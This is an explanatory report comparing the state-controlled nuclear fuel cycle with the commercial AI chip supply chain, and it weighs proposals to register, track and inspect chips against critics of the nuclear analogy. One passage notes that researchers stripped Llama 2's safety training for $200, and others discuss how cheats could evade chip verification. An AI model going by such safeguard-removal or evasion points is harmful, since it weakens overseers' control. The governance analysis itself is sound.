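# Mass-produced commercial chips and the state-controlled nuclear fuel cycle

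## How the two industries are built: stages, firms and owners

The nuclear fuel cycle is the series of industrial steps that turns uranium ore into reactor fuel and then stores or recycles the fuel after use. Governments own most of its sensitive plants, of which the world has only a few dozen. AI chips, the processors that train and run artificial intelligence systems in data centres, come from private companies, which had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025.

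People who want governments to control the most powerful AI often take nuclear control as their model. A nuclear weapon needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Both are hard to make, so anyone trying to stop the spread of weapons can watch the few places that produce these materials. Advanced AI needs very large amounts of computing power (compute), which comes from physical chips that somebody has to manufacture, ship and install. Whether the same approach could work for chips depends a good deal on who makes them, how many there are and where they end up.

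### From uranium mine to spent fuel

Kazakhstan mines about two-fifths of the world's uranium, mostly through Kazatomprom, which is three-quarters owned by the Kazakh state. Other large producers include Cameco, a publicly traded Canadian company, and Orano, which belongs mainly to the French state. Mills near the mines process the ore into a powder called yellowcake. Uranium in this form can't be used in a bomb because only 0.7% of it is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Nearly all the rest is the slightly heavier uranium-238.

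Conversion plants turn yellowcake into uranium hexafluoride, which becomes a gas when gently heated. Five companies do this commercially: Orano, Cameco, the American firm ConverDyn, Russia's Rosatom and the China National Nuclear Corporation (CNNC).

Enrichment, the next step, matters most for weapons. Operators feed the gas into centrifuges, tall cylinders that spin fast enough to push the heavier uranium-238 towards the wall, and draw off the gas nearer the centre, which contains slightly more uranium-235. Each centrifuge enriches the gas only a little, so a plant links thousands of them in cascades, with each stage passing its product to the next. Most power reactors use uranium with 3% to 5% uranium-235, while weapons designers want about 90%, and the same centrifuges can produce both. The industry measures enrichment in separative work units (SWU). A large reactor needs more than 100,000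 SWU a year, while enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb takes roughly 5,000. A plant sized for a single reactor could therefore supply about twenty bombs a year if its owner rearranged the cascades.

Four companies sell enrichment on a large scale. Rosatom, a Russian state corporation, has about 27 million SWU of yearly capacity at four sites in Russia. Urenco has about 18 million, at plants in Britain, Germany, the Netherlands and New Mexico. The British and Dutch governments each own a third of Urenco, and the German utilities E.ON and RWE together own the remaining third. CNNC, which the Chinese state wholly owns, has perhaps 9 million, though China publishes no figure and outside estimates vary. Orano has 7.5 million at one plant in southern France; the French state owns about 90% of the company and two Japanese firms own the rest. The four companies have a little over 60 million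 SWU in total, and governments own nearly nine-tenths of it when each company's capacity is weighted by its public shareholding. Other producers are small. Centrus Energy, a listed American company, runs a modest cascade in Ohio, and several countries, including Brazil, Japan, India, Pakistan and Iran, have built plants for their own programmes.

Fabricators press the enriched uranium into ceramic pellets, stack the pellets in metal tubes and bundle the tubes into fuel assemblies, each with its own serial number. Private ownership is more common at this stage. Westinghouse, for example, belongs to the investment firm Brookfield and Cameco. The assemblies go to a little over 400 power reactors in about thirty countries. A large reactor of the most common type holds 150 to 200 assemblies, each containing around half a tonne of uranium.

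Spent fuel contains plutonium, which forms in the reactor out of uranium-238. Most countries leave it in the fuel, which they keep in cooling pools and later in dry casks. Reprocessing plants chop up the rods, dissolve them in acid and separate out the plutonium and the leftover uranium, which is why weapons experts worry about reprocessing as much as about enrichment. Only two companies reprocess fuel at commercial scale. Orano's complex at La Hague in Normandy can take 1,700 tonnes of spent fuel a year, and Rosatom's Mayak plant in the Urals about 400. Britain shut its last reprocessing plant in 2022. Japan Nuclear Fuel, which belongs mainly to the country's electric utilities, began building an 800-tonne-a-year plant at Rokkasho in 1993 and has postponed its completion more than two dozen times. India and China also reprocess fuel, in smaller state plants.

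The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), based in Vienna, runs checks called safeguards to verify that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. A state declares its material and records every transfer. The agency then audits the records and measures the material to see whether the declared amount is there, which is called material accountancy. It also puts seals on containers and cameras over storage ponds, and its inspectors make some 3,000 visits a year. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. The five weapon states the treaty recognises do not have to. They offer a list of civilian plants, and the agency picks a few. Russia's Rosatom, the world's largest enricher, therefore works mostly without IAEA inspectors. This exemption matters for any analogy with AI because the United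 States and China, which together have most of the world's AI chips, are both weapon states.

### From chip design to the data centre

An AI chip starts as a set of design files. Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei design most of the world's supply. *How AI Chips Are Made*, a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), estimates that designing a leading chip takes a year or longer at companies with tens of thousands of employees. Google develops its Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) with Broadcom, an American chip company. According to Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4*, Broadcom is also increasing shipments of TPUs for Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and of custom chips for Meta and for OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT.

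Most designers own no factory and send their files to the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). TSMC makes nearly all the world's AI chips, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) by the research organisation Epoch AI. Most of its plants are in Taiwan, but it is also investing in Arizona, Japan and Germany. TSMC is a listed company, and Taiwan's government holds about 6% of its shares, far less than the state holdings in Orano or Urenco.

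TSMC prints circuits on silicon wafers 30 centimetres across. It needs extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines for the finest layers, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes them. Each weighs about 165 tons, and ASML ships roughly fifty a year. Nothing in the nuclear fuel cycle depends on a single supplier in this way.

Every leading AI chip carries stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) next to the processor so that the processor spends less time waiting for data. HBM is the most expensive component of the chip. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make most of it and ship it to TSMC, which joins memory and processor into a single package. This step is called advanced packaging, and TSMC's main version is called CoWoS. TSMC makes the processor about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships and packages it with the memory about 8 weeks before shipping.

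American export controls, which require a government licence to send listed goods to certain countries or buyers, cut Huawei off from TSMC, and it now has its Ascend chips made through a separate supply chain. These chips made up roughly 6% of AI chips in 2025, but a smaller share of computing power. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* includes an estimate that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps around 1% by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory.

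AI uses very different shares of these inputs. Epoch AI estimated that four designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and HBM memory supply in 2025, but only about 12% of the advanced logic wafers, which TSMC and its few rivals make with their most modern processes. To estimate logic supply, it divided TSMC's revenue from its newest processes by estimated wafer prices and scaled up the result, since TSMC has about 90% of that market. It based memory supply on Micron's published figures for the size of the market, and interpolated packaging supply between industry reports of TSMC's capacity. To estimate demand, it converted estimated sales of each chip into wafers and memory, allowing for pieces that fail in manufacture.

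Much of this rests on guesswork, because chip companies rarely publish unit sales, and a wrong figure for die size or manufacturing yield would throw off all the shares at once. Still, no plausible error would close the gap between 90% and 12%. The gap also matters for control. In 2025 almost all the output of a packaging or HBM line went to AI, so a regulator who counted it would have come close to counting AI chips. At a leading logic factory, roughly seven wafers in eight went to phones, laptops and other products, and the regulator would have had to separate these from the AI wafers. The packaging bottleneck may not last, though, since TSMC's packaging capacity rose from 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 65,000–75,000 two years later.

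After packaging, the chain begins to include more firms. Server makers such as Foxconn, Quanta, Dell and Supermicro mount the chips on boards and build the boards into racks. One AI rack contains more than 4,500 packaged chips of all kinds, according to Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) data in Electronics360's *SIA: AI data center chips could hit $1.2 trillion by 2029* (2026). Only a small share are AI chips; Nvidia's best-known rack has 72. The rest handle memory, networking, power and control.

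Indirect sales make chips harder to trace. Nvidia often reaches its final customers through server manufacturers and other distributors, according to Epoch AI's account of how it estimates chip ownership. Nvidia books the revenue when it delivers to the immediate buyer, which may be an assembler that does not intend to run the chips. Trade statistics suggest that some chips are diverted before they reach their intended customers. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, though a mismatch in customs data cannot by itself prove smuggling.

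Most of the racks end up in large data centres. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at a single AI site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. One early record-holder, Colossus 1 in Tennessee, reached a capacity equivalent to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips in September 2024. It belongs to SpaceXAI, the AI business that Elon Musk's SpaceX acquired, but its listed user is Anthropic, a competitor.

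That arrangement has no close counterpart in the nuclear industry. A utility has to take delivery of the uranium it burns, whereas a company can rent AI chips over the internet from a cloud provider, including from another country. Chips can also be rented through several companies in turn, as when Microsoft rents from smaller cloud firms and then rents the same capacity to its own customers.

### How many chips there are

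A simple count of chips says little about computing power, because they differ so much. Epoch AI therefore converts them into H100-equivalents (H100e), after the Nvidia chip that was the most widely used in 2023 and 2024. The method in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* is to take the highest number of 8-bit arithmetic operations a chip can perform per second, according to its specifications, and compare it with the H100's:

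H100e = number of chips × (the chip's peak 8-bit operations per second ÷ the H100's)

Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100 equivalents (H100e). The H20, which Nvidia weakened to comply with export controls on China, counts as about 0.15 H100e. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates put H20 sales at about 139,000 in early 2024, or 21,000 H100e.

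The H20 is worth more in practice than its rating of 0.15 H100-equivalents suggests. It is slow at arithmetic, but it has fast memory, which matters a great deal when a company runs a finished model for its users. Epoch AI has since published another index that accounts for memory and communication between chips. The two measures diverge widely. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI chips* listed a finding that the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while plain compute had grown 2.6-fold. Anyone who writes a legal threshold in H100-equivalents would have to decide whether that difference matters.

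Epoch AI estimates that the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by the last quarter of 2025, with a combined computing capacity of about 20 million H100-equivalents (H100e). Nvidia made up about half of the units and over 66% of the capacity. Chips take weeks or months to install, so Epoch AI put the operational total at 16 million H100e, assuming that a chip starts running one quarter after its sale.

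Those totals are a year old. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, by Josh You of Epoch AI (October 2026), found that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the whole stock has grown at the same pace, it will reach roughly 50 million H100e by the end of 2026, though this is an extrapolation. Figures for Google's chips also suggest rapid growth. Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, according to You's *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*. Their combined capacity was 2 million H100e, a tenth of the capacity the whole industry had sold by the end of 2025.

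Even the best public chip counts, from Epoch AI, are uncertain. For most chips and quarters, its 90% intervals run from about two-thirds to one and a half times the central estimate. Epoch AI is most certain about Nvidia, which has disclosed some of its shipments, and least certain about Amazon's Trainium chips. In January 2026 it noted in its data that it was relatively confident Amazon had shipped more than 2 million Trainium2 chips over two years. In March it cut its estimate from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million after incorporating Amazon's own disclosures. The nuclear industry also has measurement errors, but it does not have to infer its stocks from quarterly earnings.

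The counts are also incomplete, because they cover only dedicated AI chips from five designers. They exclude Meta's and Microsoft's custom chips and the consumer graphics processors (GPUs) that Nvidia and AMD sell by the tens of millions each year, mostly for gaming.

### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, the American "hyperscalers" that run very large fleets of data centres, together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI put their share at 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about 5 million H100 equivalents (H100e), around a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Close to 4 million of that came from its own TPUs, with an interval of 3.1 to 4.5 million.

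A small group of companies holds about 71% of the world's AI compute, few enough for a regulator to meet with all of them at once. That is comparable with enrichment, where four companies have nearly all the capacity. But smaller cloud companies, SpaceXAI, Chinese firms and many other buyers hold the remaining 29%, almost 6 million H100 equivalents, and no public source breaks it down completely.

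There are some signs that companies other than the hyperscalers own a growing share of AI chips. Nvidia told investors that its top five customers accounted for slightly over half of its data-centre revenue in the quarter to January 2026, and that its other customers had led the growth. Google used to keep its TPUs in its own data centres, but Anthropic planned to buy large numbers of them in 2026. Ownership data for 2026 would be needed to show whether the hyperscalers' share has started to fall.

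Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* uses the word "owner" loosely, assigning chips to the company that appears to control them, regardless of legal title. Some of the chips listed under SpaceXAI may belong partly to outside investors, and Meta's planned Hyperion data centre will have joint owners. Other data centres serve as collateral for loans. Researchers can work with this ambiguity, but an official register of chips would have to resolve it, because somebody would have to be answerable for each entry.

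Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimated that smugglers had brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e by then, with a median of 660,000. Adding the median raises China's share to a little over 8%. A newer estimate, from October 2026, uses customs records to track where chips ended up instead of who bought them. It found that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China, including Chinese-made chips. These methods have little in common, so the fact that they give fairly similar figures is some reason to believe them. None of the figures includes chips that Chinese firms rent in other countries.

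The companies that build the most advanced AI models are mostly tenants. OpenAI rents from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud firm CoreWeave, and Anthropic has relied mainly on Google and Amazon. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers were using in December 2025, for research, for training and for serving customers:

| Developer | Compute in use (million H100e) | 90% interval |
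|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

The ranges for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because nobody outside those companies knows how they divide their chips between their AI laboratories and everything else. The central estimates add up to about 6.1 million H100e, a bit under two-fifths of the 16 million in operation. Google and Meta use many of the remaining chips to choose the advertisements and posts that people see, and cloud companies rent others to businesses of every kind. Rules aimed at the makers of frontier models would therefore not cover most AI chips, and rules aimed at the chips themselves would also affect a large amount of ordinary commerce.

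### What the industries sell

The semiconductor industry sold about $792 billion of chips in 2025, according to the SIA. AI chips have become a large part of that. Nvidia's data-centre revenue rose from $15.0 billion in the fiscal year to January 2023 to $115.3 billion two years later, according to Epoch AI's tabulation of its accounts, and reached about $194 billion in the year to January 2026. That revenue includes networking equipment and complete systems as well as chips, but Nvidia's AI business still came to between a fifth and a quarter of the value of all chips sold worldwide. Broadcom, the next largest supplier, forecast $21.7 billion of AI chip revenue for one quarter in autumn 2026, a rate of nearly $87 billion a year.

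These chips sell for far more than they cost to make. Epoch AI estimated that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together spent roughly $53 billion on components in 2025, including processors, memory, packaging and final assembly. Nvidia alone took in $111 billion from its computing products in nine months of that year. The firms that design the chips therefore have a lot to lose from any rule that limits how many they may sell, or to whom.

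The chip industry expects to grow much further. The SIA and the consulting firm Deloitte think sales of chips for AI data centres could reach $1.2 trillion in 2029, over 50% more than the world spent on all chips in 2025. Electronics360 reports that they also expect companies and governments to invest more than $4 trillion in data centres through 2028, including $2.8 trillion in semiconductors. The SIA is a trade association with reasons to forecast high, and the 2029 figure is an upper bound ("as much as"), but Nvidia's sales over the past three years make the forecast hard to dismiss.

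Uranium passes through few hands at enrichment and then goes to some 400 reactors at known addresses. AI chips pass through even fewer hands while they are in production, and then scatter:

| Stage | Who does it | How concentrated it is |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD, Huawei | Nvidia has over 66% of capacity; more firms are starting their own designs |
| EUV lithography machines | ASML | One supplier |
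| Fabrication | TSMC; a separate chain for Huawei | TSMC has about 90% of advanced production |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Three firms make most of it |
| Advanced packaging | Mainly TSMC | Four designers took over 90% of CoWoS capacity in 2025 |
| Server assembly and distribution | Foxconn, Quanta, Dell, Supermicro and many others | Many firms, in several countries |
| Ownership | Five hyperscalers, smaller clouds, AI developers, other companies | Five firms own 71%; no complete public list of the rest |
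| Use | AI developers, cloud customers and the people who use their products | Five developers use under two-fifths; OpenAI alone serves around a billion people |

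## The view that chips can be controlled much as uranium is

Very few companies handle AI chips before they leave the packaging plant. Some researchers therefore think governments could register each chip at that stage and then track it to its final data centre, much as they track uranium. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gave the fullest early version of the argument. Its nineteen authors worked at OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, Cambridge and elsewhere, and did not all endorse every claim.

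They start with the main things a developer needs to build an AI system, which are data, algorithms and compute. Data and algorithms are information, so anyone who has a copy can make another. The American government ran into this problem in the 1970s, when it tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. Only one user at a time can use a given piece of a chip's computing power, and whoever holds the chip can cut off everyone else's access. A large cluster of chips also needs a building, heavy cooling and perhaps 100 megawatts of electricity, which makes it hard to hide. Two of them estimated that only about 140 data centres of that size existed in 2023.

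### A scarce input that governments could track

In an appendix, Sastry and colleagues compare the two production chains. Just as enrichers can produce uranium for reactors or for weapons, developers can use chips to train models below or above some level of capability. Both chains take a lot of time and capital, and both lead to products with safe and dangerous uses. Regulators can also grade uranium by its share of uranium-235 and chips by measures such as operations per watt.

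The authors think accounts like those the IAEA checks for nuclear material could cover chip factories, the chips and the data centres that receive them. Serial numbers, tamper-proofing, inspections and satellite images would help verify these accounts. The authors are encouraged by the nuclear record, because few countries have built nuclear weapons since 1945 and no terrorist has used one. They give the control regime some of the credit, but concede that North Korea got round it.

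Proponents of this view even think that chips are in one respect easier to control than uranium. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of exporting countries, keeps a list of dual-use goods, which are industrial products that can also help to make nuclear weapons. Each item on the list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, whereas some steps in chip production rely on only one. This is good evidence that governments could probably keep tools from a would-be chipmaker more easily than from a would-be uranium enricher. It is much weaker evidence that they could control finished chips, which factories ship by the million.

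### A chip as a kind of centrifuge

Uranium is a material, while a chip is a machine that processes data. Sastry and colleagues correct their own comparison of the two in a footnote, writing that a chip resembles a centrifuge that enriches uranium and a data centre resembles an enrichment plant. Data passes through a chip as uranium passes through a centrifuge, but data cannot be weighed.

This changes what an inspector would count. The IAEA has to measure uranium, and every measurement has some error. Chips need only item accounting, which tracks separate objects by identity and location. A chip is in its rack or it isn't. But the number of machines at a site only tells an inspector what the site could do. Nuclear analysts turn a plant's capacity into a "breakout time", the shortest time in which a country could enrich enough uranium for one weapon. The same sum works for a training run:

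days = operations needed ÷ (number of chips × peak operations per chip per day × share of peak achieved)

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set reporting rules for models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. An H100 performs at most about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and Sastry and colleagues assume that a developer gets 30% of that. At that rate, a site with 100,000 H100s would reach the threshold in about 39 days. A regulator with a perfect count of chips could calculate this, but could not tell from the count whether the owner had trained such a model or used the chips for something else, such as ranking advertisements.

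Baker (2023) points out in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that nuclear inspectors can also detect, from some distance away, the particles that centrifuges scatter when they make weapons-grade uranium, and that AI has no obvious equivalent. Baker also describes the nearest precedent for counting the machines themselves, the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. It allowed the IAEA to monitor centrifuge production sites and stores of spare centrifuges, with methods that included counting and numbering. Iran then had roughly 20,000 centrifuges, about a thousandth of the number of AI chips that companies had sold by the end of 2025.

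### Radiation and released models

Sastry and colleagues admit several other limits. Chips give off no radiation, so border guards can't find them with a detector. Many of the methods inspectors use on uranium and plutonium depend on matching radioactive emissions to the properties of the material, and none of these would work on chips. Enriched uranium also has few uses, while a capable model has many, so having a model is weaker evidence of what the owner intends.

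The release of model weights has no nuclear parallel. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. Plans for a nuclear bomb, by contrast, are often of little use to someone without the material or the practical skill. A person with moderate skill who has the weights could skip training, which is the step that chip controls cover and takes far more compute than running the model. Changing a released model can also be cheap. Researchers removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 with $200 and a single GPU.

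Chip controls also weaken with time. Better chips and algorithms keep lowering the cost of any given capability, so work that once needed a large data centre moves to hardware outside the controls. Sastry and colleagues expect this and want society to use the delay that controls provide to prepare its defences. This aim is more modest than that of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which is meant to stop the bomb from spreading. Chip controls would mostly determine when a capability spreads and who has it first.

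### Lessons from nuclear inspections

Baker, who did most of the research as a contractor with OpenAI's policy team, asked whether countries could verify each other's compliance with an AI treaty. The study covers three kinds of nuclear agreement: non-proliferation treaties, arms limits the United States agreed with the Soviet Union and later Russia, and test bans. The strongest verification system of each kind had no known major failure, but weaker earlier systems failed. Before 1991, Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in buildings next to those it had declared to the IAEA, whose inspectors had little power to look beyond declared sites.

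Baker then took the main objections that negotiators had raised to nuclear inspections and asked how they would apply to the chips that developers use for large training runs. One objection is that companies would fear for their secrets. The United States and the Soviet Union had worse fears, yet they told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, and under the later New START treaty, inspectors counted warheads beneath soft covers that hid the design. Another is that governments might resist a system without precedent. The IAEA met the same resistance, so it began with research reactors, moved on to all of a country's declared plants, and started to look for undeclared ones only after the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear program.

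The remaining objection is cost. Baker thinks it manageable because inspectors can check a random sample. Suppose a serious violation requires M chips out of a total of N. To have a probability p of finding at least one of them in a year, inspectors must examine n chips:

n = log(1 − p) ÷ log(1 − M/N)

Baker assumed a total of 2.5 billion chips, far more than existed, and violations involving 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Inspectors would then need to examine between 58,000 and 580,000 chips a year to have a 90% chance of detecting a violation. By Baker's rough count, the IAEA examines about 140,000 items a year in its physical inventories. If the total were instead the 20 million AI chips sold by the end of 2025, inspectors would need to examine only about 4,600 a year to have the same chance of detecting a 10,000-chip violation.

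That low number holds only if the list of chips is complete. Inspectors draw chips at random from the list, so they can discover that a registered chip is missing from its declared rack, but they can never draw one that nobody registered. Baker would cover this gap with monitoring at chip factories, video surveillance and tips from intelligence agencies. Such tips were the main source of the IAEA's leads on secret sites in Syria, North Korea and Iran.

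Baker calls the conclusion "qualified optimism", and the qualifications are large. Engineers would first have to find affordable ways to verify what a chip has done without exposing its owner's secrets. Governments would have to set up a limited inspection system early, with powers they could extend later. Baker also leaves open whether inspections would take a similar amount of work to those in the nuclear case, and the cost estimates assume that ordinary commercial chips offer no loophole.

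### Tying chip sales to safeguards

Countries also need a reason to let inspectors in. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes access to chips as the incentive. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids its members to export nuclear material or processing equipment to countries without nuclear weapons unless IAEA safeguards apply. Under Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement, members would likewise refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any country that did not meet the safeguards of a new International AI Agency. A country that later complied could buy them again.

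Belfield, who was also a lead author of the 2024 paper with Sastry and Heim, describes four stages. Exporting countries would first set up an official chip registry to record each advanced chip and its transfers. They would then add random audits and make the last recorded holder responsible for any missing chip. Later chips would carry security features. One feature, location verification, checks where a chip is by timing its response to a coded signal. Another would slow or disable a chip unless an outside party kept renewing its permission to run. Members would not withhold chips from countries outside the system until the last stage.

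The plan needs few participants at the start, because the key chip companies are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. It also helps that chips, unlike uranium, go out of date within a few years, so a country that stockpiled them would soon fall behind.

Belfield accepts that the agreement would encourage smuggling, push excluded countries to build their own chips and seem unfair to buyers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. In 2024 Belfield judged smuggling to be relatively small. Epoch AI's later median estimate puts smuggled chips at only about 3% of the world total, but that is slightly more than SpaceXAI was using at the end of 2025, so a single buyer with all of them could have competed with a leading developer.

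Refusing to export chips is also a weak threat against the countries that make them. Most AI compute goes to the United States, where Belfield would have to rely mainly on domestic regulation. China has its own, much smaller supply of chips, and Belfield thought an agency made up of American allies was more likely than one that included China. The result would look much like the nuclear system, which exempts the recognised weapon states.

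### From counting chips to checking their use

Several of the people behind these early proposals have since revised them. Heim and Miles Brundage, another lead author of the 2024 paper, co-wrote *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), which puts much more weight on what the chips are doing. Inspectors would have to confirm that declared uses of large clusters follow the rules, and that nobody is running undeclared work in a known data centre, a hidden one or a large scattered collection of chips.

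Baker's 2023 argument relied on mechanisms inside the chips, which are one of six layers of verification in the new scheme. Two more layers use devices outside the chips, one to tap the connections between them and the other to measure quantities such as power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes and interviews the easiest to start, though both depend on how many people know about a violation and how loyal or convincing those people are. They expect cheats to find ways round the technical layers until research has made substantial progress, and some insecure chips might need replacing. They also argue that if governments could verify how foreign buyers use chips, they might drop some blanket export bans and let American companies sell more.

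Other proposals keep the nuclear model but add to it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes "compute security", which would direct chips to legitimate users, as export controls do for fissile material. It pairs this with protection for model weights and safeguards in the models themselves. These measures help against theft, but not against a developer who publishes weights on purpose. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* defends "Plan A", under which the United States and China would both know where all the AI chips are, so that neither had to trust the other. China would be a founding party to that deal.

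Researchers at Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) compared inspection regimes using a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties. They doubt that any single precedent will be enough for an AI treaty, and expect it to need a new model, probably a hybrid of existing ones such as the IAEA and the chemical weapons regime.

### What has to be true of the market

The case depends first on scale. Belfield assumes that the most capable models will keep needing more compute, and that a training run in 2030 could use tens of millions of H100-equivalents and five gigawatts of power. Only five to ten companies could then afford one, and regulators could concentrate on them. Belfield says the proposals would be much less useful if adding compute stopped improving models, if algorithms improved greatly or if developers learned to train across many sites. The case also depends on the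 threshold for oversight. Baker and colleagues want oversight of any use of thousands of chips for several months, and 20 million chips could form 2,000 clusters of 10,000.

Ownership also has to stay concentrated among companies that can keep reliable records. Belfield thought a registry could start with reports from as few as six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. That list leaves out Oracle, one of the five hyperscalers, and every smaller owner.

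On the demand side, control requires AI chips to remain distinct from the chips that everyone else buys. Sastry and colleagues estimated that data-centre AI chips made up less than 1% of all high-end chips produced in 2022, and Belfield cited the figure to show how little of the industry the controls would affect. By 2025, four AI chip designers were using about 12% of the world's advanced wafers. The two figures are not directly comparable, because an AI processor takes up far more of a wafer than a phone chip does, but the controls would now affect a much larger business than in 2022.

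Lennart Heim's interview *on the compute governance era and what has to come after* opens with the objection that chips, unlike uranium, are everywhere. Heim responds by proposing to limit access to supercomputers. Sastry and colleagues would also leave consumer hardware alone, but they concede that this boundary may not last. They see no fundamental reason why someone could not train a model on many linked gaming GPUs. This would be less efficient, but a determined buyer might accept that. Governments would then have to rely more on measures other than chip controls.

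## The view that a mass-market technology cannot be governed like nuclear material

If people can train models on linked gaming cards, rules that cover only supercomputers will miss some training. More broadly, many critics argue that the nuclear approach fails because nuclear controls depend on materials that few organisations can make and few need, whereas businesses and households worldwide want AI.

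Afina and Lewis (2023) gave an early statement of this view in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, from Chatham House, a research institute in London. They wrote that nuclear inspectors can look for traces of a few special materials, whereas AI is mainly software, and companies increasingly design its applications for everyone to use. They therefore called AI "the very opposite of nuclear weapons".

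The view that a mass-market technology cannot be governed like nuclear material combines two objections, one about software and one about the market. If a few state-owned factories made all the world's AI chips, in small numbers, and sold them only to governments, the market objection about millions of chips, private owners and eager customers would largely disappear. The software objection would remain, because anyone with access to a finished model could still copy it.

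Klyman and Piliero (2024) argue in *AI and the A-bomb*, an article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, that nobody can do much to stop a model spreading once a developer has released it openly. Sastry and colleagues had already conceded this. But someone who copies a model still needs chips to run it. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made this point to Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, in an April 2026 interview, arguing that a million copies of a model that can hack are much more dangerous than a thousand, and that running them takes computing power.

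Klyman and Piliero point out that governments have no monopoly on the chips, talent or knowledge needed to build advanced models. In 2023 companies built 51 notable models and governments built two. But that count doesn't measure who owns the chips, and most leading developers rent theirs from a much smaller group of owners. Klyman and Piliero also call compute one aspect of AI that governments can control, because only a few countries make powerful enough chips.

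### Horowitz and Kahn's three arguments

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who have both worked on AI policy at the Pentagon, argue for this view most fully in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They give three reasons for rejecting the nuclear model.

Horowitz and Kahn first argue that AI is a general-purpose technology. Nuclear power supplies less than 10% of the world's energy, and the most important use of nuclear fission in international politics is still the bomb. AI has uses across the whole economy, and Horowitz and Kahn expect most of them to be either commercial or military uses other than weapons. A rule that withholds chips could affect banks, hospitals and advertisers as well as the company training a dangerous model, while one that withholds enriched uranium affects power stations and a few research reactors.

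Klyman and Piliero also think nuclear inspectors have a clearer line to enforce between peaceful and military use. The United States has nuclear energy arrangements with nearly 50 countries, which receive reactor fuel and agree not to enrich uranium themselves. AI has no comparable step that a country could give up while keeping the peaceful benefits. Klyman and Piliero overstate how clear the nuclear line is, since the same centrifuges can make fuel or bomb material, and France separates plutonium for use in civilian reactors. Their argument is stronger when based on demand. Most countries lose little by buying enrichment from the few companies that sell it, whereas a country that gave up its AI data centres would have to rent computing power from abroad for a growing part of its economy.

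Horowitz and Kahn's second reason is that AI has no "excludable" input, one that suppliers can keep from people they don't trust. They describe the nuclear regime as an export cartel, a group of suppliers who agree on whom to sell to, which works only if its members control something outsiders cannot get without them. Chips come closest to being such an input, and Horowitz and Kahn acknowledge how much of the supply depends on TSMC, ASML and Nvidia, but they don't think this is enough. Tight controls have not stopped smuggling, which Huang now also admits, as Mollman and Feldman (2026) report in *Jensen Huang hearing*. Better algorithms reduce the need for chips, and Chinese companies have a strong incentive to make their own.

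Nuclear material is less scarce than this view implies. Many countries have uranium ore. Enriched uranium is manufactured, and the hard part is building the machines that enrich it. Nuclear suppliers also lost control of their technology. In the 1970s the engineer A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from a Dutch contractor of Urenco to Pakistan, and his network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. The nuclear regime did not collapse, partly because it never relied on suppliers alone. The IAEA also inspects material that countries produce themselves, as Japan and Brazil do. If chips prove hard to withhold, that would most weaken Belfield's plan to refuse them to countries outside an agreement. A plan to count and inspect chips inside willing countries could still work, provided those countries included the ones that made their own chips.

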